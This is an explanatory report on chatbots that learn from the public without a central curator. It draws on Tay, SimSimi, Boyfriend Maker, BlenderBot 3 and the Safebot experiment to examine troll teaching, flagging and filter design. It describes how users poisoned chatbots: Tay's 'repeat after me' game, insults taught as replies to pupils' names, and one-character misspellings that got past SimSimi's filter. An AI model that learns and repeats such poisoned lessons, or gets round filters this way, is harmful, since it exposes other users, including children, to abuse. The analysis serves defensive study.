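# Limiting offensive output in chatbots taught by many users without a central curator

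## What does it mean for many users to teach a chatbot without a central curator?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its makers usually write its replies by hand or train a language model on text they choose. Some chatbots also learn from the public, so a sentence that one user supplies, or a habit that many users reward, turns up in conversations with strangers. This can make a chatbot livelier and cheaper to build, but it also gives every user a small say in how the chatbot treats everyone else, and some users teach it to be abusive. Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016, learned from users to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

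A central curator is a person or team that reviews what a chatbot may learn or say before it reaches users. Without one, the chatbot depends on the good faith of the people who talk to it. A user who teaches, rates or labels in good faith is a helper, and one who does so in bad faith is a troll. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) use these terms in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, but they also count careless users as trolls.

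### Four routes from users to a shared chatbot

The most direct method is explicit teaching, in which a user tells the chatbot how to reply to a particular message. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) describes Safebot, an experimental chatbot that starts with no replies. When it has no answer to "Do you have hobbies?", it asks the user for one. If the user offers "I like to read and play computer games", that becomes a taught response, which Safebot gives to the next person who asks about hobbies. SimSimi, a commercial chatbot, also takes replies from its users.

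Users can also teach a chatbot without meaning to. Cleverbot, created by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, reuses what earlier visitors typed. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, describes the first minute of such a program's use. A visitor types "hello". The program stores this as a way to start a conversation and, with no other lines to use, replies "hello". The visitor then types "how are you?", which the program stores as a response to "hello". After some years, it may have tens of thousands of stored answers to "how are you?", and it picks one by comparing the whole current conversation with past ones. Carpenter called the result a "conversational Wikipedia", according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. Cleverbot's forerunner, Jabberwacky, went online in the 1990s. A blog post titled *Jabberwacky*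 quotes its website's claim that the program "stores everything everyone has ever said". Carpenter's program had won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike chatbots, by the time MIT Technology Review published *How To Be Human* (2006).

Retraining on conversations changes the model that produces the chatbot's replies, which goes further than storing lines for it to look up. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimates the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the conversation and mainly on the user's latest message. If the estimate is above 0.5, the user's message becomes an example for the model to imitate. If it is below 0.5, the chatbot says "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The user's answer, such as "my favorite food is pizza", becomes a different kind of example,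 which trains the model to predict the correction it would receive. The developers periodically retrain the model on both kinds of example together.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) do something similar with a modern language model. They sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 26.5% of them tried an earlier request again and included some feedback on the previous answer. A model rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using that feedback, and training then favours the rewrite over the original.

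The last way users can teach a chatbot is by rating its messages. Users of BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot from Meta, could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a thumbs down opened a short list of possible reasons (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Ratings that come from ordinary users during normal use, rather than from paid annotators, are called organic feedback. Most messages get no rating, so developers often use past ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a new response good. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart, something users gave to about one message in a thousand. Training the assistant to score well on this reward model raised the number of hearts by up to 28% in a live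 test. When pushed too hard, the training also produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", a sentence nobody had taught it. Ratings don't give a chatbot new text to learn, so a troll who only rates can't plant a particular insult but can reward insults the model already produces.

### What users offer, and why nobody can read it all

One reason to let the public teach a chatbot is cost. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) let people play characters in a fantasy game called LIGHT and trained the other characters on what the players wrote. The only expense was advertising the game, and each line cost a fifth as much as one from a paid worker. Over 13,000 players took part, compared with about 1,050 workers in the earlier paid collection, and the models improved with each round of retraining.

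The other reason is that users talk about what they care about, while paid workers follow instructions. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 on material from its public site, the share of responses rated good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. Hancock and colleagues found that user examples helped more when their model had fewer examples to start with. Adding 120,000 examples from users to a starting set of 20,000 raised the model's accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 30.3% to 39.7%, but the gain was only 1.6 points with a starting set of 131,000.

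It is much less clear how much a modern model learns from chance remarks in conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found an improvement on one benchmark and none on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) attributes such disappointing results to the scoring, because the language models used as judges often fail to recognise a genuinely corrected answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations and got gains on most tests, though some were small and one model did worse on hard prompts. These tests measure usefulness, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still have learned to produce offensive output.

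The benefit of learning from users grows with their number, but the curator's work grows at the same rate. In the first phase of Chkroun and Azaria's experiment, 93 people taught 564 pairs of sentence and response, about six each, which one person could read in an afternoon. Cleverbot received 4 to 7 million interactions a day when Existor described it. At five seconds apiece, reviewing 4 million of them would keep roughly 700 people busy for eight hours every day. Reviewers would have to read the sentence each reply answers, because "Yes, definitely" is harmless or vile depending on the question. Chkroun and Azaria call inspecting every lesson "tedious and not tractable", which seems right for any popular chatbot.

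### What a chatbot learns and what it says

Offensive output is a reply that insults, threatens or harasses the person who receives it, or that demeans a group of people. BlenderBot 3's list of thumbs-down reasons separates "Rude / Inappropriate" replies from those that are off topic, nonsensical or look like advertising, which may annoy people just as much but aren't offensive in this sense. Setting matters too. A thief in LIGHT who announces a plan to steal your money is playing a part, but the same words from a digital assistant would be alarming. A flag is a user's report that the chatbot said something offensive, and a false flag is such a report made in bad faith about a harmless reply.

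A chatbot can learn an insult without ever saying it. Cleverbot had kept about 1.4 billion interactions by 2016 but drew its replies from only 279 million, largely because of computing costs, though Existor also applied filters that "largely ban swearing and explicit sexual references". In the self-feeding chatbot, users' messages changed how the model ranked possible replies, but the replies themselves came from a fixed stock of 127,712 lines, all from earlier conversations between paid workers. A troll could have made the model choose worse replies but couldn't have added new ones, a protection that is missing from models that compose their own sentences.

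The point at which a safeguard acts therefore matters. Blocking a reply at the last moment leaves the lesson in place, so the chatbot can still express it in other words. A lesson stored as a database entry is easy to remove. Safebot, for example, can trace any reply to the pair that produced it and to the user who taught that pair. But once a model has been retrained on a lesson, there is no entry to delete. Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 in large batches and never during a conversation, which left time to clean the material before it could affect anyone.

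### How a program compares and sorts messages

Any automatic safeguard must recognize when two sentences have similar meanings, because a troll whose insult is blocked will rephrase it. The common tool is the sentence embedding, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Safebot uses a ready-made model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns any sentence into 512 numbers.

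To measure closeness, treat each list as an arrow and look at the angle between the two arrows. For lists *a* and *b*, the cosine distance is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, which is very close. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at a right angle and give 1. In Chkroun and Azaria's example "Do you have hobbies?" lies 0.17 from "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" and 0.67 from "Any plans for tonight?" They set Safebot's limit at 0.3, so the two questions about hobbies get the same answer and the question about tonight doesn't. Had they set it at 0.7, someone asking about tonight's plans might have heard about computer games.

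Distance only measures how similar two sentences are. To judge whether a message is acceptable, developers use a safety classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark messages as safe or unsafe. Ju and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe. Suppose a classifier tested on the same mix marks 120 messages as unsafe and is right about 80 of them. Its precision, the share of messages it marks as unsafe that are unsafe, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of unsafe messages that it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its error rate, the share of all messages that it labels wrongly, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, because it marks 40 safe messages as unsafe and misses 20 unsafe ones.

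The error rate alone can make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that marked every message as safe would be wrong about only 10% of these messages but would catch none of the unsafe ones. Ju and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe messages and the accuracy on unsafe messages. That classifier would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

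Higher precision tends to come with lower recall. To spot dissatisfied users, Hancock and colleagues first wrote a list of typical complaints by hand. It had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.27, so it was nearly always right when it flagged a user as dissatisfied, but it missed almost three in four dissatisfied users. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples scored 0.84 on both. User reports can be imprecise too. When Xu and colleagues showed paid workers the 2,272 BlenderBot 3 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, the workers judged 46% of them to be good responses. Some of those flags may have been deliberately false, and others honest disagreements or accidents, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

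### How much curation is left

None of these chatbots is free of curation. LIGHT's developers screened all of its characters' possible lines for offensive language before the game went live. Even the "raw" conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used came from a set other researchers had already curated. So "without a central curator" can only sensibly mean that nobody reviews every lesson.

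Some choices, such as setting a threshold, take the same effort for a hundred users as for a hundred million. But one choice for everybody may suit some users much better than others. For example, Existor's hand-made lists of banned phrases were fuller in English than in most other languages, at a time when English made up less than a third of Cleverbot's use.

Six questions bring out the hidden choices behind any method:

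1. Who supplied the starting material? The self-feeding chatbot began with up to 131,000 examples from paid workers' conversations.
2. Which ready-made models does the method rely on? Ju and colleagues' search for trolls starts from a classifier that had already learned to recognise offensive language.
3. Who set the thresholds, and how? Chkroun and Azaria tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 before they settled on 0.3.
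4. Who wrote the fixed phrases and rules? Safebot recognises an objection by comparing it with 441 phrases, which 50 paid workers proposed and three judges sifted.
5. Who decided which signals count, and for how much? Han and colleagues picked hearts over thumbs, and gave them a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 beside 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness.
6. Who still checks individual lessons or replies, and how many? For BlenderBot 3's successor, three paid workers judged each message in a sample of about 23,000, out of more than five million.

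## What kinds of offensive behaviour do users teach, and how common are they?

SimSimi, which got into trouble in several countries over several years, is a better guide than Tay to what people teach a chatbot. Tay is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by its users, and its posts are well known, but it is hard to establish how much of their content it learned from users.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a flippant 19-year-old American woman. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay's starting material as anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, and Microsoft expected conversations with the public to make the chatbot smarter. By the time MIT Technology Review published *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), Tay had over 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft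 withdrew it about 16 hours after its release.

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from "repeat after me", a game in which the chatbot posted whatever a user dictated. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* follows one user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay and turned to the game after Tay at first declined to comment. Another function circled a face in a photograph and put a caption over it, and it worked the same way on pictures of Hitler and Donald Trump. Word spread on Twitter and on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in. A chatbot only has to copy the last message to do this, which requires no learning, but someone who sees only a screenshot of the tweet can't tell that a user dictated it.

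Some replies don't fit that pattern. When a user asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered "It was made up", followed by a clapping-hands emoji. Nobody had dictated those words, but users may not have taught them either. They could have come from an earlier user's message or from the public data Microsoft began with. They could also have been a stock phrase that Tay attached to the question without understanding the subject.

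Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first statement, printed in Fortune (2016), attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told the trade magazine eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), which sounds more like misuse of a feature. Finally Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't explain what the vulnerability was. A case study by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes Lee as saying that Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering" and had tested Tay with diverse groups of users. Tay had filters for vulgar language and safe, ready-made answers on a few subjects,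 such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

Outsiders disagree about what caused Tay's offensive output. In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) write, based on press reports and other secondary accounts, that Tay added every conversation to its training database, learned the phrases it repeated, and had no filter on what it learned. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the real cause was poor quality control. He believed "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, an open-source library for rule-based chatbots. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* supports this view and describes Tay as "backdoored, not turned".

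Thomas was also guessing from the outside, using tweets and message-board posts. But a rule is the better explanation for the repeated tweets, because gradual learning doesn't account for instant, word-for-word copying. The rule doesn't explain the Holocaust answer. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that Tay learned an insult from one user and later used it in a reply to another, so the case is strong evidence that trolls organise quickly but rather weak evidence about what a chatbot learns from them.

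The setting probably mattered as well. Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan, and BuzzFeed News reports that the company saw nothing like this there. Xiaoice, the Chinese chatbot, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Rivas and colleagues blame Twitter's culture of trolling for much of the difference, and suggest that Tay would have done better on a site with stricter moderation. That is plausible, but the chatbots also differed in language and perhaps in design, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the audience.

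### SimSimi and Boyfriend Maker

The South Korean company ISMaker launched the chatbot SimSimi in 2002. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) explains that SimSimi doesn't learn automatically. Users enter new replies by hand, so someone must have typed each insult and chosen the message that triggers it.

In Thailand, SimSimi became a craze in early 2012. Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* reports that it started with no Thai and learned the language within weeks from early users, who were "all too eager to teach it politics and profanity". It often made offensive remarks when someone mentioned a politician by name, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. The technology minister warned that users who posted libellous replies online could face prosecution, even if the program had produced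 the words. The culture minister wanted the developer to remove the rude comments and admitted, "We can't screen the use of SimSimi the way we monitor the Internet." Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) includes press quotations from an education scholar who thought the app was a fad and said many young people knew when such language was appropriate.

PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. Such a list can remove swearing but not an insult made of ordinary words, such as "the prime minister is a fool". The developer later withdrew the Thai language, and SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". Later accounts call this a ban, though Fierce Network describes a withdrawal under political pressure. Questions in English about the prime minister still produced insults.

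In Ireland in 2017, pupils typed their own names into SimSimi and received abuse, according to the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*. A bully could teach the app an insult as the reply to a classmate's name, and the classmate who read it couldn't tell who had written it. Liam Hackett, an anti-bullying campaigner, said that this could make victims paranoid, because "it isn't a direct person who is actually saying it to you". Schools wrote to parents, and the company temporarily cut off access in the Republic, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*.

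A year later it happened again in Brazil, where the app was popular with children. People accused SimSimi of sending sexual language, bullying messages and death threats, and in April 2018 the company suspended the app in the country. It called the suspension inevitable and admitted that SimSimi had recently had a "significant negative social impact" there.

The company has since built several protections, most of which depend on its users. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company labels taught responses. The app shows a user five items and asks whether each is offensive. The company already knows the answers to two of them, and the server rejects the work of anyone who gets those wrong. Ten users label each item and earn credit to spend in the app. During conversations, SimSimi gives an evasive answer such as "I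 will not answer that sentence" when it recognises an inappropriate message. Users can also report anything it says. On its App Store page, SimSimi promises to act against the account that created the reported content, but warns that "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed".

The last layer is an age limit. Webwise's *Explained*, a guide from an Irish online safety site, gives SimSimi's rating as 16, and Apple's store now lists it as 18. The limit protects children from offensive content that the other layers miss, as long as they don't lie about their age. Ordinary users do most of the reading, while the company writes the policy, sets the test items and handles reports.

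SimSimi's engine also carried language into other products. Boyfriend Maker was a dating game by the Japanese studio 36You in which players chatted with a virtual boyfriend. Each player had a separate boyfriend, but the shared engine could use words from one player's chats in conversations with others, at least within the same language and market. Players posted excerpts in which the boyfriend answered innocent questions, such as what kind of wedding cake the couple would have, with explicit sexual language.

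Apple removed Boyfriend Maker, a game rated for ages 4 and over, from its store in November 2012 after reports of references to violent sexual acts and paedophilia. A presumably tamer version, Boyfriend Plus, returned the following April. It isn't certain that other players had supplied the offensive lines, because the engine may also have drawn on song lyrics, films and conversations between people. Users of SimSimi's own app know that strangers write the replies, but Boyfriend Maker presented the same material as the words of the player's own character.

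### Six kinds of offence

These cases suggest six kinds of offensive behaviour. The examples in the table are deliberately mild, and most of them are invented.

| Kind | Mild example | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Insult in reply to an innocent message | "Yes, she's really boring", in answer to "Do you know Anna?" | SimSimi in Ireland |
| Hate speech | "People from that town are all thieves" | Tay |
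| Sexual content that reaches children | A flirtatious answer to a question about homework | Boyfriend Maker |
| Threat | "I'm watching you" | SimSimi in Brazil |
| Political or commercial message | "Vote for Smith", in answer to "What should I eat tonight?" | Tay's praise of Donald Trump |
| Reply that is offensive only in context | "I agree with you!", after a hateful remark | Microsoft's Zo, Tay's successor |

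In the first kind, unlike the others, the user asks an innocent question. A child who types a name has done nothing to invite abuse and can't avoid it by being polite. By contrast, two people who swear at each other may both be enjoying themselves, and someone who insults a chatbot has little reason to complain about a rude reply. Song and colleagues define an insult as language that disrespects an individual and hate speech as language that attacks a group for its characteristics. Hate speech can therefore hurt people who never use the chatbot, especially if the chatbot posts in public, as Tay did.

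Whether sexual content is offensive depends on who receives it. Song and colleagues used keywords to sort English SimSimi conversations by topic and found that sex accounted for 47.9% of the stretches they could classify. Users often began the sexual role-play themselves. An adult who asks for an explicit reply has no cause for complaint, but the same reply is harmful when it reaches a child or someone who wanted to talk about something else. The number of explicit messages is therefore a poor measure of harm.

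How frightening a threat is depends on what the reader believes the chatbot can do. SimSimi's company gives the example "I'm watching you" in its answer to users who ask whether the chatbot can see them through the camera. It can't, and somebody taught it the sentence "to embarrass others". But a frightened user doesn't know that, and a classmate who taught the chatbot a threat may mean it.

Political and commercial messages differ from the other kinds on the list because a slogan or an advert needn't demean anyone. They are included because a troll can teach them to a chatbot in the same way and because political messages easily turn into abuse. One of Tay's tweets called the sitting president a monkey and then declared that "Donald Trump is the only hope we've got". In Thailand, the dispute was over whether a rude remark about a politician was an offence at all.

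The last kind is the hardest to catch because the words themselves are harmless. SimSimi has its users label each taught response together with the message it answers. Even that may not be enough, because a chatbot that compares meanings will also use the response after messages that only resemble the original. A well-meaning helper could teach "Sounds great!" as an answer to "I'm going to see my sister", and the chatbot might then give it to someone who writes "I'm going to hit my sister".

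### What a chatbot does without a teacher

These six kinds differ in content. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) instead divides harmful replies by the chatbot's role in the conversation. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) repeats this division and describes SafetyKit, a later collection of tools and datasets for assessing the harm a chatbot might do.

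In the instigator effect, which Dinan and colleagues also call the Tay effect, the chatbot starts the offence by producing harmful content. Whether content is harmful can depend on the listener. In their mildest example, a chatbot called ALANA read out a newspaper article containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is acceptable unless a child is listening.

The yea-sayer effect occurs when a user makes an offensive remark and the chatbot agrees or responds unsuitably in some other way. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Zo, which replied "Heck women:(" to the claim that women exaggerate their problems at work. Tay is an odd example of the instigator effect, since repeating a slur on request is much closer to what ELIZA did. But anyone on Twitter could see Tay's replies,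 so a remark it only echoed for one user could look to everyone else like one it had started.

The impostor effect is bad advice in a dangerous situation. In one test that Dinan and colleagues describe, a person told Apple's assistant Siri about taking the painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock and named it after the person's back pain. The person concluded that drinking was fine until ten, which the researchers judged could be fatal. Siri's reply didn't insult or threaten anybody, but the effect matters for a chatbot that the public teaches, because a troll could teach it a lethal answer to a medical question in polite language, and a filter that looks for abuse would let it through.

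Users have to teach a chatbot only some kinds of offensive behaviour. An insult about a particular schoolchild has to be taught, because the general text on which developers train a model won't pair the insult with the child's name. Users usually also have to teach it an advert for somebody's shop, or a slogan that it gives in answer to a question about dinner. General insults, hate speech, sexual language and threats can all come from the original training text. Dinan and colleagues report that models trained on large datasets repeat the derogatory associations in them and can even amplify them. xAI's Grok, one of Tay's successors on social media, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, so a chatbot can offend in public without a "repeat after me" game.

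Users may also provoke offensive language with a leading question or a stream of abuse, without teaching the chatbot anything. If the chatbot doesn't learn from the exchange, only that conversation is affected, whereas a taught response can appear in other people's conversations. Someone who reads only the offensive reply can't always tell whether it was provoked or taught.

A chatbot can agree with an offensive remark without any user teaching it to, because it doesn't understand what it is agreeing with. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), who trained a simple model on filtered conversations. The model produced less offensive language but still answered abuse badly, sometimes with what looked like flirting and sometimes with aggression. Dinan and colleagues conclude that better data and models may fix the instigator effect, but that the other two effects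 require a chatbot to recognise the situation it is in. If they are right, blocking everything trolls teach would solve only part of the problem.

### How often users are abusive, and how often they teach abuse

Estimates of abuse vary. Dinan and colleagues cite a range of 5% to 30% of users' messages. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which toxic language, including sexual language, made up between 10% and 44% of interactions, and one that found profanity almost 30 times as common with chatbots as between people. These studies measured how people talk to a chatbot. Someone who swears at it in private without teaching it anything is no danger to other users, so a developer can't tell from these figures how many lessons are bad.

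Data from SimSimi give a more direct measure. Song and colleagues had labels for 40,152 message-response pairs that 19,825 users taught it in English between 2019 and 2021. With the cut-off at five of ten votes, 25.38% of the pairs, or roughly 10,000, counted as offensive. SimSimi chooses its replies from 141.6 million pairs.

Probably fewer than a quarter of the lessons were taught in bad faith. The label applies to the whole pair, so a user who taught "Please don't talk to me like that" as an answer to a swear word might have added to the total while trying to help. Others may have taught sexual replies for their own amusement, without thinking about who else would read them. People who enjoy swearing may also be drawn to a chatbot that is famous for it. But the figure shows that offensive lessons are not rare on an open platform, and a method designed for one bad lesson in a thousand would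 not have worked here.

Song and colleagues also looked at 6,254,261 exchanges from ordinary conversations with SimSimi over a similar period. In 319,059 of them, or 5.1%, the chatbot refused to answer because it detected something inappropriate. This figure can't be compared with the 25% for taught pairs, because it counts only what a filter detected.

What users did after a refusal is better evidence of their intentions. The researchers checked whether any of the next three messages was an altered version of the blocked one, differing by fewer than three characters, such as "sûck" for "suck". They counted 26,930 such attempts, about 8% of the refusals, and 73.55% of the attempts got a normal answer. Some of these users may have been correcting typing errors, but a small group evidently tries again when the filter stops them.

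A few people can expose many others to abuse. Rivas and colleagues write that Twitter traced most abuse reports to less than 1% of its accounts. SimSimi users taught about two pairs each on average, but Song and colleagues don't say how the offensive pairs were distributed among users. The distribution matters because a few hundred people who taught ten thousand offensive pairs would be much easier to single out than ten thousand people who taught one each.

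### What BlenderBot 3's users did

The public site for BlenderBot 3, open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms, gives a fuller picture of how a crowd behaves. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022 that users had agreed to share, and paid workers to judge a sample of about 13,000 messages.

The workers judged 10.3% of human messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's. They rated 66.3% of human messages as good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's. Inappropriate messages were only part of the reason for the lower human rating, since people ignored what the chatbot had just said about as often as they wrote something inappropriate.

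Xu and colleagues describe about 30% of participants as holding adversarial conversations or sending toxic messages. To reach this figure, they ran the site's safety classifier over the conversations and called a conversation adversarial if more than 5% of its messages were flagged, and standard otherwise. The adversarial group had 60,128 conversations, or 26% of the total, and contained 29% of the human messages. The rule sorts conversations rather than people, so the same person could appear in both groups.

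Users' messages were inappropriate 23.0% of the time in adversarial conversations and 4.8% of the time in standard ones, while BlenderBot 3's rates were 2.4% and 0.59%. If those rates hold for all the messages, adversarial conversations account for about 29% of BlenderBot 3's messages and 62% of its inappropriate ones. Xu and colleagues attribute most of its unsafe messages to users who goaded it or were abusive themselves, but by this estimate more than a third of its inappropriate messages came in conversations that their rule counts as standard.

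Xu and colleagues call the 5% line "relatively arbitrary", and its effects are easy to see in conversations that average about 23 messages. One flagged message out of 19 is enough to make a conversation adversarial, but two out of 40 are not. Lower cut-offs give quite different totals:

| Cut-off for flagged messages | Conversations counted as adversarial | Inappropriate human messages, standard and adversarial | Inappropriate chatbot messages, standard and adversarial |
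|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 4.8% and 23.0% | 0.59% and 2.4% |
| 2% | 42% | 2.9% and 17.9% | 0.3% and 1.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 2.6% and 16.2% | 0.3% and 1.8% |

With a cut-off of 1%, a single flagged message is enough to class any conversation of fewer than 100 messages as adversarial. Longer conversations have more chances to include one, so the rule partly selects for length. At this setting, adversarial conversations average 31 messages, against fewer than 16 for the others. But at every setting, human messages in the adversarial group were more likely to be inappropriate, by a factor of nearly five with the 5% cut-off and about six with the lower ones. The difference between the groups is therefore real, although the exact size of the adversarial group is unknown.

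The classifier was unreliable. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 51 out of 100 for spotting unsafe messages in labelled data from the deployment, while a version that Meta retrained on such data scored 98. The test was rather unfair to the older classifier, which had screened the chatbot's replies on the live site, so any unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already missed. But Xu and colleagues used the older classifier to divide the conversations. It also can't detect motives, so a curious visitor testing the chatbot's limits looks much like one who hopes to make it abusive for everyone.

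The share of users who misbehave varies with the setting. Before the launch, Meta brought in a small group of visitors through advertising, and they were much less adversarial than later visitors. After the launch, news stories and social media posts brought many conversations about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues also point to the fantasy game LIGHT, where most players behaved well while earning points for playing a character convincingly. In a separate study, they found that a friendly cartoon face encouraged friendlier conversation. A developer who expects 30% of users to misbehave may therefore greatly overestimate the problem for a game and underestimate it for a chatbot that has just been in the news.

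People who talk badly to a chatbot may still rate its replies honestly. Paid workers judged that 80.9% of the replies users had liked in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. They also thought that 50% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 44% in standard ones, so the adversarial flags were only a little less reliable. Xu and colleagues suspect that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine, so discarding everything these users contributed would also have discarded many honest ratings.

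## Can users correct the chatbot by objecting to what it says?

Most users aren't rude to a chatbot, and many who are still judge its replies honestly, so users might be able to do the curator's job together. When a user objects to an offensive reply, Safebot stops giving that reply to anyone. Chkroun and Azaria tested an early version on four people in *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2018) and a fuller version on 192 people three years later.

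### From an insult to a refusal

Safebot keeps its sentences in four datasets:

| Dataset | What it holds | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Main response dataset | Taught responses, each with the sentence it answers, its teacher and the date | Users |
| Malicious dataset | Responses that users have marked as offensive, with the teacher and the person who objected | Users |
| Criticism dataset | Ways of objecting, such as "That was not nice" | Paid workers, before the launch |
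| Natural language understanding dataset | Answers to Safebot's own questions, such as "cancel", and what each one means | The researchers |

Users can't edit the criticism dataset, so a troll can't strike "Watch your language!" off the list of objections.

Safebot has three states, which determine what it does with a sentence. It starts in the interactive state, where it looks for a stored reply. If it finds none and the user agrees to supply one, it moves to the learning state. If the user objects to what it has just said, it may move to the investigation state.

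One participant in the larger experiment taught the chatbot a reply for anyone who called blue a terrible colour: "I think you are a terrible human." If another user later says that blue is an ugly colour, Safebot gives the same insult because the two remarks are similar. Suppose the user replies, "Watch your language!" The closest match to this objection is in the criticism dataset, so Safebot begins an investigation. It checks that the insult was unwelcome and asks whether it was "very inappropriate or just not related". If the user calls it unrelated, Safebot deletes the lesson. If the user calls it offensive, Safebot moves the response to the malicious dataset and puts a mark against the person who taught it. In both cases, it then invites the user to teach a better answer.

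Safebot can now use the insult to recognise others. Suppose a second troll tries to teach it "You are a horrible person" as the answer to a question about food. Safebot searches the main and malicious datasets for the response closest to the new one. If the closest is in the main dataset, Safebot accepts the lesson. Here the closest is probably the remark about a terrible human, which is in the malicious dataset, so Safebot refuses the lesson and warns the troll that the response may be inappropriate.

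This test depends only on which dataset holds the lesson's nearest neighbour, with no fixed limit like the 0.3 that Safebot uses to find replies. The result therefore depends on what other people have taught. An insult that nobody has flagged stays in the main dataset, where it makes similar insults look acceptable. A harmless lesson on a new subject may have no close neighbours, and Safebot will refuse it if the nearest one is a flagged insult.

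The test also ignores the sentence that the response answers. A troll could teach "Sounds great!" as the answer to a cruel remark, and Safebot would accept it. If someone then flagged that reply, Safebot might refuse when a helper tried to teach it to say "Sounds great!" about a holiday. Because the malicious dataset starts empty, someone has to receive the first insult of each kind before Safebot can refuse the next.

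### Defences against false flags

Trolls can also object to what the chatbot says. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) points out that on websites that rely on user reports, disgruntled people can coordinate to overwhelm the moderators and target views they oppose. Chkroun and Azaria foresaw a similar danger for Safebot, since a few users who called every response offensive could make it "forget all it has learned". A false flag removes a harmless response and also adds it to the malicious dataset, where it can block anyone who tries to teach it again.

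Safebot's main defence is a counter for each response. The counter goes up by 1 whenever Safebot uses the response without drawing an objection, and down by 10 whenever someone objects. Safebot investigates only when the counter reaches zero. If a response has been used 25 times without an objection, the first objection lowers its counter to 15, the second lowers it to 5, and the third starts an investigation. If it has been used ten times or fewer, one objection is enough to start an investigation.

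The trouble is that an offensive reply earns protection in the same way if the people who receive it say nothing. Let *p* be the share of uses that draw an objection. The average change in the counter per use is then

(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If fewer than one person in eleven objects to an insult, it tends to become harder to remove as more people receive it.

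An offensive reply does first have to get through its first eleven uses, when one complaint is enough to stop it. If one person in five objects, and people react independently, there is a 91% chance of a complaint in that time. If only one in twenty objects, the chance falls to 43%. So the counter works fairly well against replies that shock most people, but badly against those that most people tolerate.

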